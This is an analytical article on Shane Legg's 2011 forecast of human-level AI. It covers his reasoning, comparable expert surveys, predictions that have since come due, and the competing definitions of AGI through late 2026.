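# Shane Legg's 2011 forecast of human-level AI: 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050

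## What Legg was asked in 2011 and what he answered

In June 2011 Shane Legg, a New Zealand computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of human-level machine intelligence at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Human-level here means roughly as capable as a person across cognitive tasks. Legg was answering a questionnaire emailed by Alexander Kruel, who posted the exchange on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of advanced AI. TIME's 2023 profile of Legg gave only the 50% by 2028 estimate. By then he was chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) is his usual term for human-level machine intelligence.

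Kruel introduced Legg to his readers as a theorist. Legg had started a doctorate in 2003 at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland, and finished it in 2008 with the thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*. His supervisor was Marcus Hutter, who developed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent machines, awarded Legg a $10,000 prize. In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, he met Demis Hassabis, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Kruel's introduction covered the thesis, the prize and AIXI but did not mention DeepMind.

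### Kruel's questionnaire

Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu, ran his interview series from 2011 to 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the email Kruel sent, in which he said that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic post and was conducting "an informal interview for a community blog". He wanted to find out how aware academics were of risks from AI. LessWrong's list of interviewees includes the AI researchers Nils Nilsson and Jürgen Schmidhuber, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

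One editor changed the description of the interview series on its LessWrong page to call it "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out", according to the page's edit history. Kruel replied, in LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, that he had twice asked the community to help refine the questions and had changed them both times.

He posted Legg's answers on 17 June 2011. There were eight questions, and the first was about timing. Kruel told Legg to assume that "no global catastrophe halts progress" and asked by what year he would assign a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance to "the development of human-level machine intelligence". Under the question he restated it as a conditional probability, in substance:

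P(human-level AI by year Y | no wars, no disasters, beneficial political and economic development) = 10%, 50%, 90%

The upright bar means "given that". Legg had to supply a year Y for each percentage. Some readers of the post could not tell whether the formula was part of the question or the answer. Kruel explained in the comments that he had sent Legg both the question and the restatement.

Legg's whole reply was "2018, 2028, 2050". He didn't define what would count as human-level AI or give his reasons, which he explained in posts on his own blog. Later in the interview, while discussing self-improving machines, he said that "human level" is "a rather vague term".

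The other seven questions dealt mostly with risk, including the chance of human extinction. In the last one, which also concerned timing, Kruel asked what milestone would make Legg expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Legg called this a difficult question and suggested a machine that learns to play a very wide range of games from raw perceptual input and applies what it understands about one game to another. At that point, he thought, "we'll be getting close". He did not say when he expected such a machine.

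Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, had asked Kruel's timing question in the same words at a conference in January 2011. Their form also contained the milestone question. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) shows that the form opened by defining a human-level machine intelligence as one that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. It also told respondents that they could answer "never". Kruel's question to Legg included neither the definition nor the option to say never. Nothing in the interview indicates that Legg had the Oxford definition in front of him, so we can't assume that his answer relied on it.

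### How to read the three years

A 10/50/90 forecast describes a spread of possible dates. Suppose someone waiting for a parcel thinks there is a 10% chance it comes by Tuesday, a 50% chance by Thursday and a 90% chance by the following Wednesday. She thinks there is a 90% chance that Tuesday will pass without a parcel, so she has not predicted a Tuesday delivery.

Legg's forecast means that, out of 100 equally likely futures, human-level machine intelligence arrives by 2018 in 10, between 2018 and 2028 in 40, between 2028 and 2050 in another 40, and after 2050 or never in the last 10. Because he gave only a 10% chance of arrival by 2018, an uneventful 2018 counts only slightly against the forecast. The median is 2028, the year by which he thought arrival was as likely as not.

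Legg assigned 40 percentage points of probability to the ten years from 2018 to 2028, an average of 4 points a year, and another 40 to the 22 years from 2028 to 2050, about 1.8 a year. He therefore thought human-level AI was more likely to arrive in a typical year of the first period than in a typical year of the second, and he left a long tail of late dates.

The forecast's probabilities also change as time passes without human-level AI. If a reader accepted Legg's forecast in 2011 and by the end of 2018 had learned only that human-level AI had not arrived, she could rule out 10 of 100 equally likely futures. Human-level AI arrives by 2028 in 40 of the remaining 90, so her probability for 2028 falls from 50% to about 44%, and the year by which she gives it even odds moves from 2028 to about 2030. Anyone who still says "50% by 2028" after 2018 has become a little more optimistic than the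 original forecast, presumably because of something that happened in the meantime.

All three figures also depend on the condition, which Kruel worded in two ways that do not quite match. The question rules out only a global catastrophe that halts progress, while the formula rules out wars and disasters in general and also requires favourable politics and economics. Read literally, the formula's condition failed long ago, since there have been wars in every year since 2011 and a pandemic from 2020. It is more sensible to follow the question's wording, under which the forecast lapses only if something stops AI research. Legg seems to have understood it this way, because in a blog post that December he gave nuclear war as an example of what he was setting aside. The phrase about political and economic development is harder to interpret. A worldwide ban on AI research would presumably break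 the condition, but it is unclear whether a deep recession or export controls on chips would.

Legg's 50% forecast was conditional, so his overall probability could have been lower. If there were a 10% chance of a catastrophe that ruled out human-level AI by 2028, and his 50% applied to the remaining 90%, the overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Legg did not tell Kruel how likely he thought such a catastrophe was, so his overall figure cannot be calculated from the interview. If a nuclear war had ended AI research in 2015, the forecast would have been void rather than wrong.

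A smaller ambiguity is whether "by 2028" means before the year begins or before it ends. Sandberg and Bostrom labelled the answer boxes on their form "Year reached", which suggests that arriving at any time in the year counts, but Kruel's question as posted has no such label. As of December 2026, the first reading leaves about thirteen months and the second about twenty-five.

### Other forecasts of the time

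Legg's dates were early for 2011, even among people who took human-level AI seriously. Several groups answered much the same question between 2009 and 2013, and the table gives each group's median answer.

| Who answered | Respondents | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, June 2011 | 1 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Kruel's interviewees, 2011–12 | 20 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| AGI-09 conference, March 2009 (Turing test) | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
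| Oxford conference, January 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Four groups of researchers, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Kruel's own interview series is the nearest comparison. *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), a page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on AI timelines, reports that Kruel interviewed 37 people and that 20 of them, presumably including Legg, gave all three years. Kruel later reworded the question, so the interviewees did not all answer the same one. AI Impacts also looked at the 27 interviewees whose answers were precise enough to use, and classed 10 of them as AGI researchers and 13 as other AI researchers.

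The AGI-09 figures come from a conference in Washington, DC for people trying to build general AI. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report questioning 21 attendees. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and one was a software patent attorney. The medians in the table, taken from AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, are for passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. That is not obviously the same as human-level machine intelligence. When some participants asked which version of the test was meant, the organisers steered them towards an hour-long conversation rather than a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass using tricks. The median year for a 50% chance of Nobel-quality scientific work was 2045. Goertzel and colleagues advised readers to take the results with "multiple grains of salt".

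The Oxford poll is the one that shares Legg's question, and its respondents were far more cautious than he was. Their median year for a 10% chance was 2028, Legg's year for a 50% chance. The earliest 50% date anyone at the conference gave was 2030, two years after Legg's. The earliest 90% date was 2050, the same as his. His 10% year, 2018, was less unusual. The earliest at the conference was 2015, and a quarter of the respondents who gave dates chose 2020 or earlier. The respondents were not hostile to the idea of human-level machine intelligence, as only two of the 35 implied that it would never come. They may have been cautious in general. On the same form, they gave IBM's Watson computer a median 64.5% chance of beating the human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which it did a month later.

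For the largest of these polls, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked when a machine would be able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming science continued without major disruption. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the 72 respondents from two AGI conferences, and 2050 among the 29 who replied from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. These medians exclude anyone who ticked "never", as 16.5% of respondents did for the 90% mark, so they skew somewhat early.

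These groups were not a fair sample of expert opinion. They were small and largely self-selected, since their members had chosen to attend a conference on the subject or be interviewed about it, and then chosen to answer. About 41% of the people at the Oxford conference filled in the form. In his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* (Anders3 2011), Sandberg called the poll "a small study of a self selected group" that "doesn't prove anything in particular". A different group could give very different answers. Müller and Bostrom report that 123 people at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

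AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to predict early dates. Those who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it, and people in general underestimate how long their own projects will take. AGI researchers also know the most about the problem, so it is hard to discount their optimism by any fixed amount. Both reasons could apply to Legg, who had a company devoted to building AGI when he answered Kruel. The first fits him better. He told TIME that he had reached the prediction while working as a software engineer, years before DeepMind existed, and he took it seriously enough to go back to university and study AI.

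## The reasoning and the probability curve behind the dates

Legg had published a version of the forecast on his blog eighteen months before Kruel posted the interview. He reviewed his predictions there at the end of each year, and he explained his reasoning at length in his December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. He wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and that sceptics would deny it had arrived when it did.

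That December he tried to quantify his beliefs and found that 2025 was his mode, the year he thought most likely. His mean, which weights each possible year by its probability, was 2028. Legg said that the probability he gave to the 2030s had pulled the mean later, and that he had not become more pessimistic. He gave a 90% probability to AGI arriving between 2018 and 2036.

In December 2010 Legg described the forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. A log-normal curve is often used for waiting times. It rises quickly from zero to a peak and then falls slowly, leaving a long tail of late dates. In December 2011, six months after the interview, he wrote that his prediction was unchanged. The year 2028 is the mean on the blog but the median in the interview.

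Legg has given two slightly different dates, both from memory, for when he first reached the forecast. In the 2010 post he said he had held it since 1999, but in 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had formed his beliefs in about 2001.

### Why the 2020s

Legg told TIME that he made the prediction after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In the Patel interview, transcribed in Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*, he said Kurzweil had persuaded him that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Legg reasoned that this would make algorithms that could use ever more computing and data increasingly valuable, giving people a strong incentive to find them. Better algorithms would then make computing and data more valuable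 and attract more investment. He expected that during the 2020s it would become possible to train models on much more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

Legg's argument in the 2009 post is somewhat different. He writes mainly about supercomputers and the brain, and doesn't mention the quantity of data. He may have left that point out of the post, or it may have become more prominent in his memory after large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text, showed how much data mattered. The post is the better evidence of what he thought at the time.

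Legg plotted the speed of the fastest computers over the previous 50 years and extended the trend. He expected about 10^18 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, or one exaflop, by 2020, and 10^20 before 2030 even if growth slowed somewhat. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms. He did not argue that AGI would appear once computers matched the brain's speed. Faster machines would still help, because researchers could search for algorithms more quickly and could get by with less efficient ones.

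A commenter on the post objected that the brain runs on about 30 watts, which suggested to him that computer hardware was on the wrong path. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock frequency. Cutting the frequency by a factor of 10 reduces each core's energy use to a hundredth, so 100 slow cores use as much energy as one fast core and do ten times the work, provided the task splits up well. Graphics chips were already moving in that direction, and Legg mentioned a paper in which they sped up the training of large neural networks about a hundredfold.

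His case for the algorithms came from neuroscience, which he was learning as a postdoctoral researcher. He thought the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", with a system for reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, underneath the systems for perception and action. The brain's version seemed to be a form of temporal difference learning, in which the learner predicts future reward and uses later, better-informed predictions to correct earlier ones without waiting for the final outcome. When Legg asked leading researchers whether they would understand this system within ten years, they said they already had a good idea of how it worked.

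Another commenter had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg answered that many people had told him reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but that its role in the brain was a good hint that they were wrong. He argued that as such hints accumulate, the range of designs researchers have to search shrinks exponentially. This is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't give a date, because nobody knew how many hints were needed or how large the range was at the start.

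Legg called the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the "really tough nut to crack". He expected little help with it from neuroscientists for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would succeed first, and that within the next ten years researchers would build learned models powerful enough to fill the role of the cortex within an AGI. He listed several candidates, including deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network that learns the structure of its data without labels.

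This was the most speculative step in the argument, and the date depended on it most. It has held up fairly well in outline. Large generative models existed by the end of 2019, and Legg told Patel in 2023 that the systems built since were "incredibly good sequence predictors" that people could extend into powerful agents. He was less accurate about the details, since the models that succeeded were transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and not any of the kinds he had listed.

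Legg had presented much of this argument two months before the post, in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarised the talk. Legg assumed that in the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (10^15 operations a second), researchers would have powerful algorithms of the deep-belief-network type, and they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well. He predicted that many groups would then be working on brain-like designs, and that the most promising would get time on exaflop supercomputers. An algorithm that was almost human-level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent on a machine a thousand times faster. He expected there would still be no practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

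### Two predictions that have come due

Legg's posts also contain shorter-range predictions, which are easier to check than the arrival of AGI.

The first was the exaflop machine, which he expected by 2020. He used scores from LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a very large system of linear equations. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by the same test. According to TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022), the first machine on the list to pass one exaflop was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 1.102 exaflops on 30 May 2022. Japan's Fugaku had held first place for the previous two years. TOP500's *Highlights* (2022) gives its score as 0.442 exaflops, so the fastest listed machine in 2020 ran at less than half the predicted speed.

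China may have built an exascale machine before Frontier. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) notes that by many accounts China already had two exascale systems, one running for more than a year, but had submitted neither to the list. That would date the first exascale machine to the spring of 2021 or earlier. Either way, Legg's ten-year forecast was off by a couple of years at most.

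His longer-range hardware forecast, 10^20 operations a second before 2030, is doing much worse. The fastest supercomputer in November 2026 was China's LineShine, at 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The forecast requires a machine about 45 times faster. The record has only doubled in the four and a half years since Frontier, and at that pace it would not reach 10^20 until about 2050.

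The list has become a poor guide to how much computing AI researchers have, though. Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* that AI data centres are absorbing the new hardware, and that the latest list had the fewest new systems in its history. AI training can also use less precise arithmetic than LINPACK requires. In 2022, Frontier reached 6.86 exaflops on a test that allows lower precision, six times its LINPACK score. The slowdown in the LINPACK record therefore does little to weaken Legg's argument about AGI, which depended on researchers having enough computing power.

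Legg's second prediction was about AI itself. In his December 2011 post, *Goodbye 2011, hello 2012*, he wrote that he expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", or by the end of 2019. He described a system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. It would also solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

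Readers who later revisited this prediction suggested Gato, which DeepMind published in May 2022. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained a single neural network on 604 tasks and used the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training) for all of them. Its abilities included playing Atari games, chatting, captioning images, stacking blocks with a real robot arm and navigating a simulated 3D world (*Foundation Models in Robotics*, 2023).

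Gato matches the description well on vision, movement and language, but none of the listed abilities involves sound. It was also weak on new problems. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that Gato needed further training before it could handle unfamiliar tasks, because its input was too short to hold enough examples to learn from on the spot. Gato also arrived nearly two and a half years after the deadline.

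The essay *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis* argues for an earlier system, OpenAI's language model GPT-2, which it credits with "arguably vindicating the spirit" of the prediction. GPT-2 came out in 2019, so it met the deadline, but it handled only text. By then researchers had rudimentary learned systems for each of the abilities on Legg's list, but nobody had combined them into the single system he had asked for. On a strict reading the prediction failed, though by a small margin for a forecast made in 2011, before deep learning had become the dominant approach to AI.

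### Objections to the forecast

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the future of AI, left the first comment under the 2009 post. He was struck by Legg's confidence. He argued that if people with similar ability and similar knowledge of AI and neuroscience would not settle on the same dates, Legg needed a good explanation of why they disagreed before putting 90% on an 18-year window.

Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed theoretical neuroscience, thought about how it might help in designing an AGI, and took the growth of computing power seriously. Those he had asked had "roughly similar estimates". He acknowledged a probable selection bias, both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all three subjects.

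Shulman then offered a counterexample: Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist with strong expertise in AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly with Legg's estimates, especially the 90%. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." He thought cognitive science was unlikely to contribute much to AGI because the papers he had seen seemed shaky and speculative, but he conceded that he had not read many.

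Shulman's argument was stronger. The selection effect that AI Impacts describes among AGI researchers also applies to Legg's small group, so the group's agreement is weak evidence. Legg's reply also supports his central date better than it supports his confidence in that date. Someone could accept everything he said about the brain and computing and still think researchers might need 40 years to replicate the cortex.

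A more general objection is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which lets them get credit for working on something important without being proved wrong until late in their careers, if at all. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this idea on 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s. They reduced each prediction to a single year and measured how far ahead it was. Predictions 16 to 25 years ahead were the most common, making up 21 of the 62 they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

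The forecast Legg gave Kruel in 2011 fits the pattern of predicting AI in about twenty years, since 2028 was then 17 years away. But a forecaster who always expects AI in twenty years has to keep moving the date, and Legg did not. If he had always predicted AI 17 years away, his date would now be 2043. Because he kept to the 2020s, he could be proved wrong while still working in the field.

That answers the charge that he kept putting the date off, but it does not show that the date was well founded, since he could have picked it under the same bias in 1999 or 2001 and then stuck to it.

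Armstrong and Sotala also gave reasons to expect poor forecasts of AI from anyone. Experts do best when they get quick feedback, and AGI forecasters get almost none. They also argued that people can predict progress reasonably well when it takes steady work, but mostly can't when it takes new insights. Legg's argument needed both kinds of progress. The growth of supercomputers was steady work, but finding a substitute for the cortex would take insights, so the uncertainty on his final date should have been wide. To his credit, he published interim predictions that people could check, which Armstrong and Sotala recommend and many forecasters in their collection did not do.

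Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that Armstrong and Sotala had relied on a misread spreadsheet when they concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. The column they had taken to separate the two groups recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, and "expert authority" was one of the possible methods. Several people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

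Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by type of predictor. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The data were sparse, but the clustering remained and was strongest among AGI researchers, the group that included Legg.

### Two different curves

Legg's blog and his interview answer can't both describe the same log-normal curve, although they sound like the same forecast. This follows from a short calculation, not Legg's own, that uses his published numbers.

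On a log-normal curve, the logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve. One consequence is that the wait until the 50% point is as many times longer than the wait until the 10% point as the wait until the 90% point is longer than the wait until the 50% point. If the waiting starts in year s, the interview answer therefore requires

(2028 − s) / (2018 − s) = (2050 − s) / (2028 − s)

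The solution is s ≈ 2009.7. From then, the three waits are 8.3, 18.3 and 40.3 years, each 2.2 times the one before. The spread of the curve, σ (sigma), is the natural logarithm of 2.2 divided by 1.28, or about 0.615. The mode is 2022 and the mean is 2032, compared with 2025 and 2028 on the blog. The start date is close to the date of the 2009 post, which may be a coincidence. If s can vary, a log-normal can pass through any three dates in which the second gap is longer than the first, so the fit doesn't show that Legg used one to answer Kruel.

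The start year of the blog's curve has to be assumed, and 2010 fits a forecast published in the last days of 2009. The mean wait is then 18 years and the mode 15. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode is e^(1.5σ²). Here that ratio is 1.2, so σ is about 0.35, just over half the σ of the interview's curve. Starting the blog's curve in 2012 instead would move its 90% point by less than a year.

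| | Interview, June 2011 | Blog, 2009–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the curve | 2009.7 | 2010 (assumed) |
| Spread (σ) | 0.615 | 0.35 |
| 10% point | 2018 | 2021 |
| Mode | 2022 | 2025 |
| Median (50% point) | 2028 | 2027 |
| Mean | 2032 | 2028 |
| 90% point | 2050 | 2036 |
| Chance of arrival after 2050 or never | 10% | 0.7% |

The medians are only a year apart, so the two versions give similar probabilities of human-level AI by 2028. The late tails are very different, with the chance of reaching 2036 without human-level AI at about 28% on the interview curve and about 11% on the blog curve.

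The 2009 post's 90% region, 2018 to 2036, does not quite fit the blog's own curve either, since the curve puts about 87% of the probability in that range. A region that left out 5% at each end would run from mid-2019 to 2040. The shortest region containing 90% would run from 2018 to mid-2037. Legg may have meant the shortest region, since it is close to what he wrote.

Neither the posts nor the interview explains why the forecast Legg gave Kruel was wider than the one on the blog. Shulman's criticism probably had not persuaded him to widen it, because in December 2011 he restated the narrower version and said that nothing had changed. More likely, he answered Kruel informally, with a round number for the 90% date, and did not check it against the blog.

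## What "human-level" meant in 2011 and what it means in Legg's later statements

Neither version of the forecast comes with a definition of human-level AI. Legg called the term vague in his interview with Kruel, explaining that a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and that which things fell into each group would matter a great deal.

The vagueness affects how people will score the forecast. An AI that can do what an ordinary adult can do and an AI that can do what Einstein did are both human-level in some sense, and in 2025 Legg estimated that the second would arrive three to six years after the first.

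### Universal intelligence

The most precise definition Legg had published by 2011 was of intelligence in general. He and Hutter called it universal intelligence. It measures how well an agent does across every environment that a computer program could generate, with simple environments counting for more than complicated ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent is π, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Hutter's AIXI agent has the highest possible score.

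A person would have a score too, but matching it is not a workable test of whether a machine is human-level. Nobody can calculate the score, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. The length of that program also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over another. Whether a machine outscores a person could therefore depend on which language is chosen. Even if everyone agreed on a language, a machine could match a person's total by being far better at predicting simple patterns and very poor at conversation.

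In Patel's 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg called the choice of reference machine an unresolved part of the problem. Since the choice was free, he thought human intelligence in a human-like environment was the most natural reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the Legg-Hutter scale, with AIXI at its far end, and equates AGI with roughly median human intelligence.

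### Kruel's later question

Kruel later dropped the phrase "human-level machine intelligence" and asked other interviewees about AI that would match or beat people, "perhaps unevenly", in programming, engineering, mathematics and science. The words "perhaps unevenly" partly address Legg's complaint. Kruel still didn't specify which humans he meant, but he probably had professionals in mind, because he referred to "roughly professional human-level competence" in a follow-up about self-improvement.

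This version sets a high standard in only a few subjects. A machine could meet it without being able to read a friend's mood or learn a new card game. Legg was not among those who answered this version of the question, so his three dates do not answer it.

### What people can typically do

Legg told Patel that he would call a machine AGI if it could do the kinds of mental task "that people can typically do", and perhaps others. Patel asked whether beating the video game Minecraft or getting full marks on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, would be enough. Legg said that no single achievement would be. He wanted a broad suite of tests with known human scores. If a system passed, people would look for tasks that humans can typically do and the machine can't. If they tried hard and found none, he would conclude that it was probably AGI.

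Legg repeated the definition in December 2025 on Google DeepMind's podcast, in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), and now called it minimal AGI. He also made the test more specific. The suite might contain thousands of tasks, and a system that failed any of them would fail the test. People would search for failures for a month or two, perhaps longer, and could look inside the system.

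Legg argued that if the bar were any lower, an AI could pass while failing at things we expect of people. He also argued that a much higher bar would exclude many people we credit with general intelligence. For the same reasons, he was unimpressed by a proposed test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into a million. Many people would struggle to do this, and a trading program that can do nothing else might manage it.

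In the same interview, Legg said full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics, symphonies and great literature. He separated the two because an AI could do everything people can typically do even if its builders had not found all the methods needed for extraordinary work. He called anything far beyond full AGI artificial superintelligence, a term he said he had tried several times to define without success.

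### Levels of AGI

Between those two interviews, Legg helped write a more elaborate scheme, a grid called "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position*). The grid classifies systems by generality, either narrow or general, and by performance, in five levels. Emerging means about as good as an unskilled person, Competent at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert the 90th, Virtuoso the 99th, and Superhuman better than everyone. The grid leaves out physical tasks, and a system can qualify without being in use. Morris and colleagues classed the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI.

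Morris and colleagues thought that Competent AGI was probably the best match for Legg's definition, but a system could meet one standard and not the other. Competent AGI is harder to reach in one respect, because a system has to match the median skilled adult rather than typical human performance. Its English writing, for example, is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. It is easier in another respect, because the system has to reach that level on only *most* cognitive tasks, while a single failure rules out minimal AGI. Morris and colleagues did not settle on the share of tasks required, but expected it to be very high and below 100%.

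*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the grid's treatment of generality as a choice between narrow and general. They propose five degrees of generality, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

Legg also co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed plan for measurement. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as perception, memory, learning and attention, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. An AI and a large sample of people would take the same unpublished tests, and a profile would show what share of the people the AI beat on each faculty. The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education, a less demanding comparison than the skilled adults used in 2023.

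A system above the median on all ten faculties would be unlike a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. They are related, so the share is larger, but it must be below half and is probably far below. Such a system could still fall short of minimal AGI, because it could do well on average in a faculty but get a simple task in it wrong.

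### Harder definitions

TIME's profile of Legg defined AGI as an AI that can do "practically any cognitive task a human can do". Legg's similar definition covers what people can *typically* do. Some humans can prove deep theorems and some can write great novels, so TIME's wording, read literally, describes something close to full AGI. The profile also gave his 50% date of 2028 without saying that he had a lower bar in mind.

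Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, openly uses a higher standard. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His "Einstein Test" would train a system only on what was known by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. The test suits full AGI, as a check on its hardest part, but it doesn't measure typical human ability, since almost everyone who has ever lived would fail it. It also requires a model trained from scratch, because existing models have been trained on text about general relativity.

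Legg's recent usage does not clearly fit either of his two labels. In September 2026 he, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. Their launch essay reserves the term AGI for a system with every cognitive capability that the human brain has, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. That could mean doing every kind of thing the brain does at an ordinary level, which is roughly minimal AGI, or doing everything any brain has achieved, which is full AGI.

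### The systems of late 2026

Two results show how much depends on the definition. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the best agent's 2.5% in October 2025.

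In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra scores only about 21% on the same index. So the model falls short of a professional on about four in five freelance jobs, even though it solves nearly all of a set of problems far beyond most mathematics graduates. This fits Legg's 2011 remark about machines being superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

| Definition | Standard of comparison | Range of tasks | Position in late 2026 |
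|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | None | All computable environments | No threshold to meet |
| Kruel's later question | Probably professionals | Science, mathematics, engineering, programming | Closest to being met, especially in mathematics |
| Minimal AGI | Typical people | Everything cognitive that people can typically do | Not met: some basic failures remain |
| Competent AGI | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | Close on some work, unproven overall |
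| Full AGI | The most gifted people | The whole range of human cognition | Not met |

The FrontierMath score is strong evidence on Kruel's later question and on the mathematical part of full AGI. It is only weak evidence of minimal AGI, because a typical person would score about zero on Tier 4 and nobody doubts that AI can beat that.

The freelance score is the better evidence about Competent AGI, and 41.3% is closer to parity than it looks. If two equally good professionals did every project, each would match or beat the other at least half the time, so parity is 50%, or higher if there are many ties. Fable 5.2 is still below that, and freelance projects are only one part of cognitive work. The score is much weaker evidence about minimal AGI, because a typical person would also do badly at a professional's job.

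Failure at easy tasks counts against minimal AGI. In December 2025 Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that AI systems were poor at learning new skills over a long period, as a person does in a new job. He also said they were shaky on visual reasoning and might misjudge which of two cars was bigger when one was further away, or miscount the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of this. According to Constantin, the launch essay of September 2026 acknowledged that systems still failed at some basic tasks and predicted that the gaps would close soon. That month Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved.

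Fable 5.2 came out two months later and may have closed some of the gaps, but that is hard to check. In March, Burnell and colleagues judged that existing benchmarks could not reliably measure AI's cognitive abilities, with large holes in their coverage of learning, attention, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and social cognition. The suite that Legg's test begins with therefore still had to be built.

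### Has the target moved?

The podcast's host, Hannah Fry, raised the 2028 date with Legg. They agreed that it referred to minimal AGI, and he pointed to his blog from 2009. The post there, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, describes the milestone only as "roughly human level AGI". A critic could say that Legg has kept the date by adopting a less demanding definition of human-level AI.

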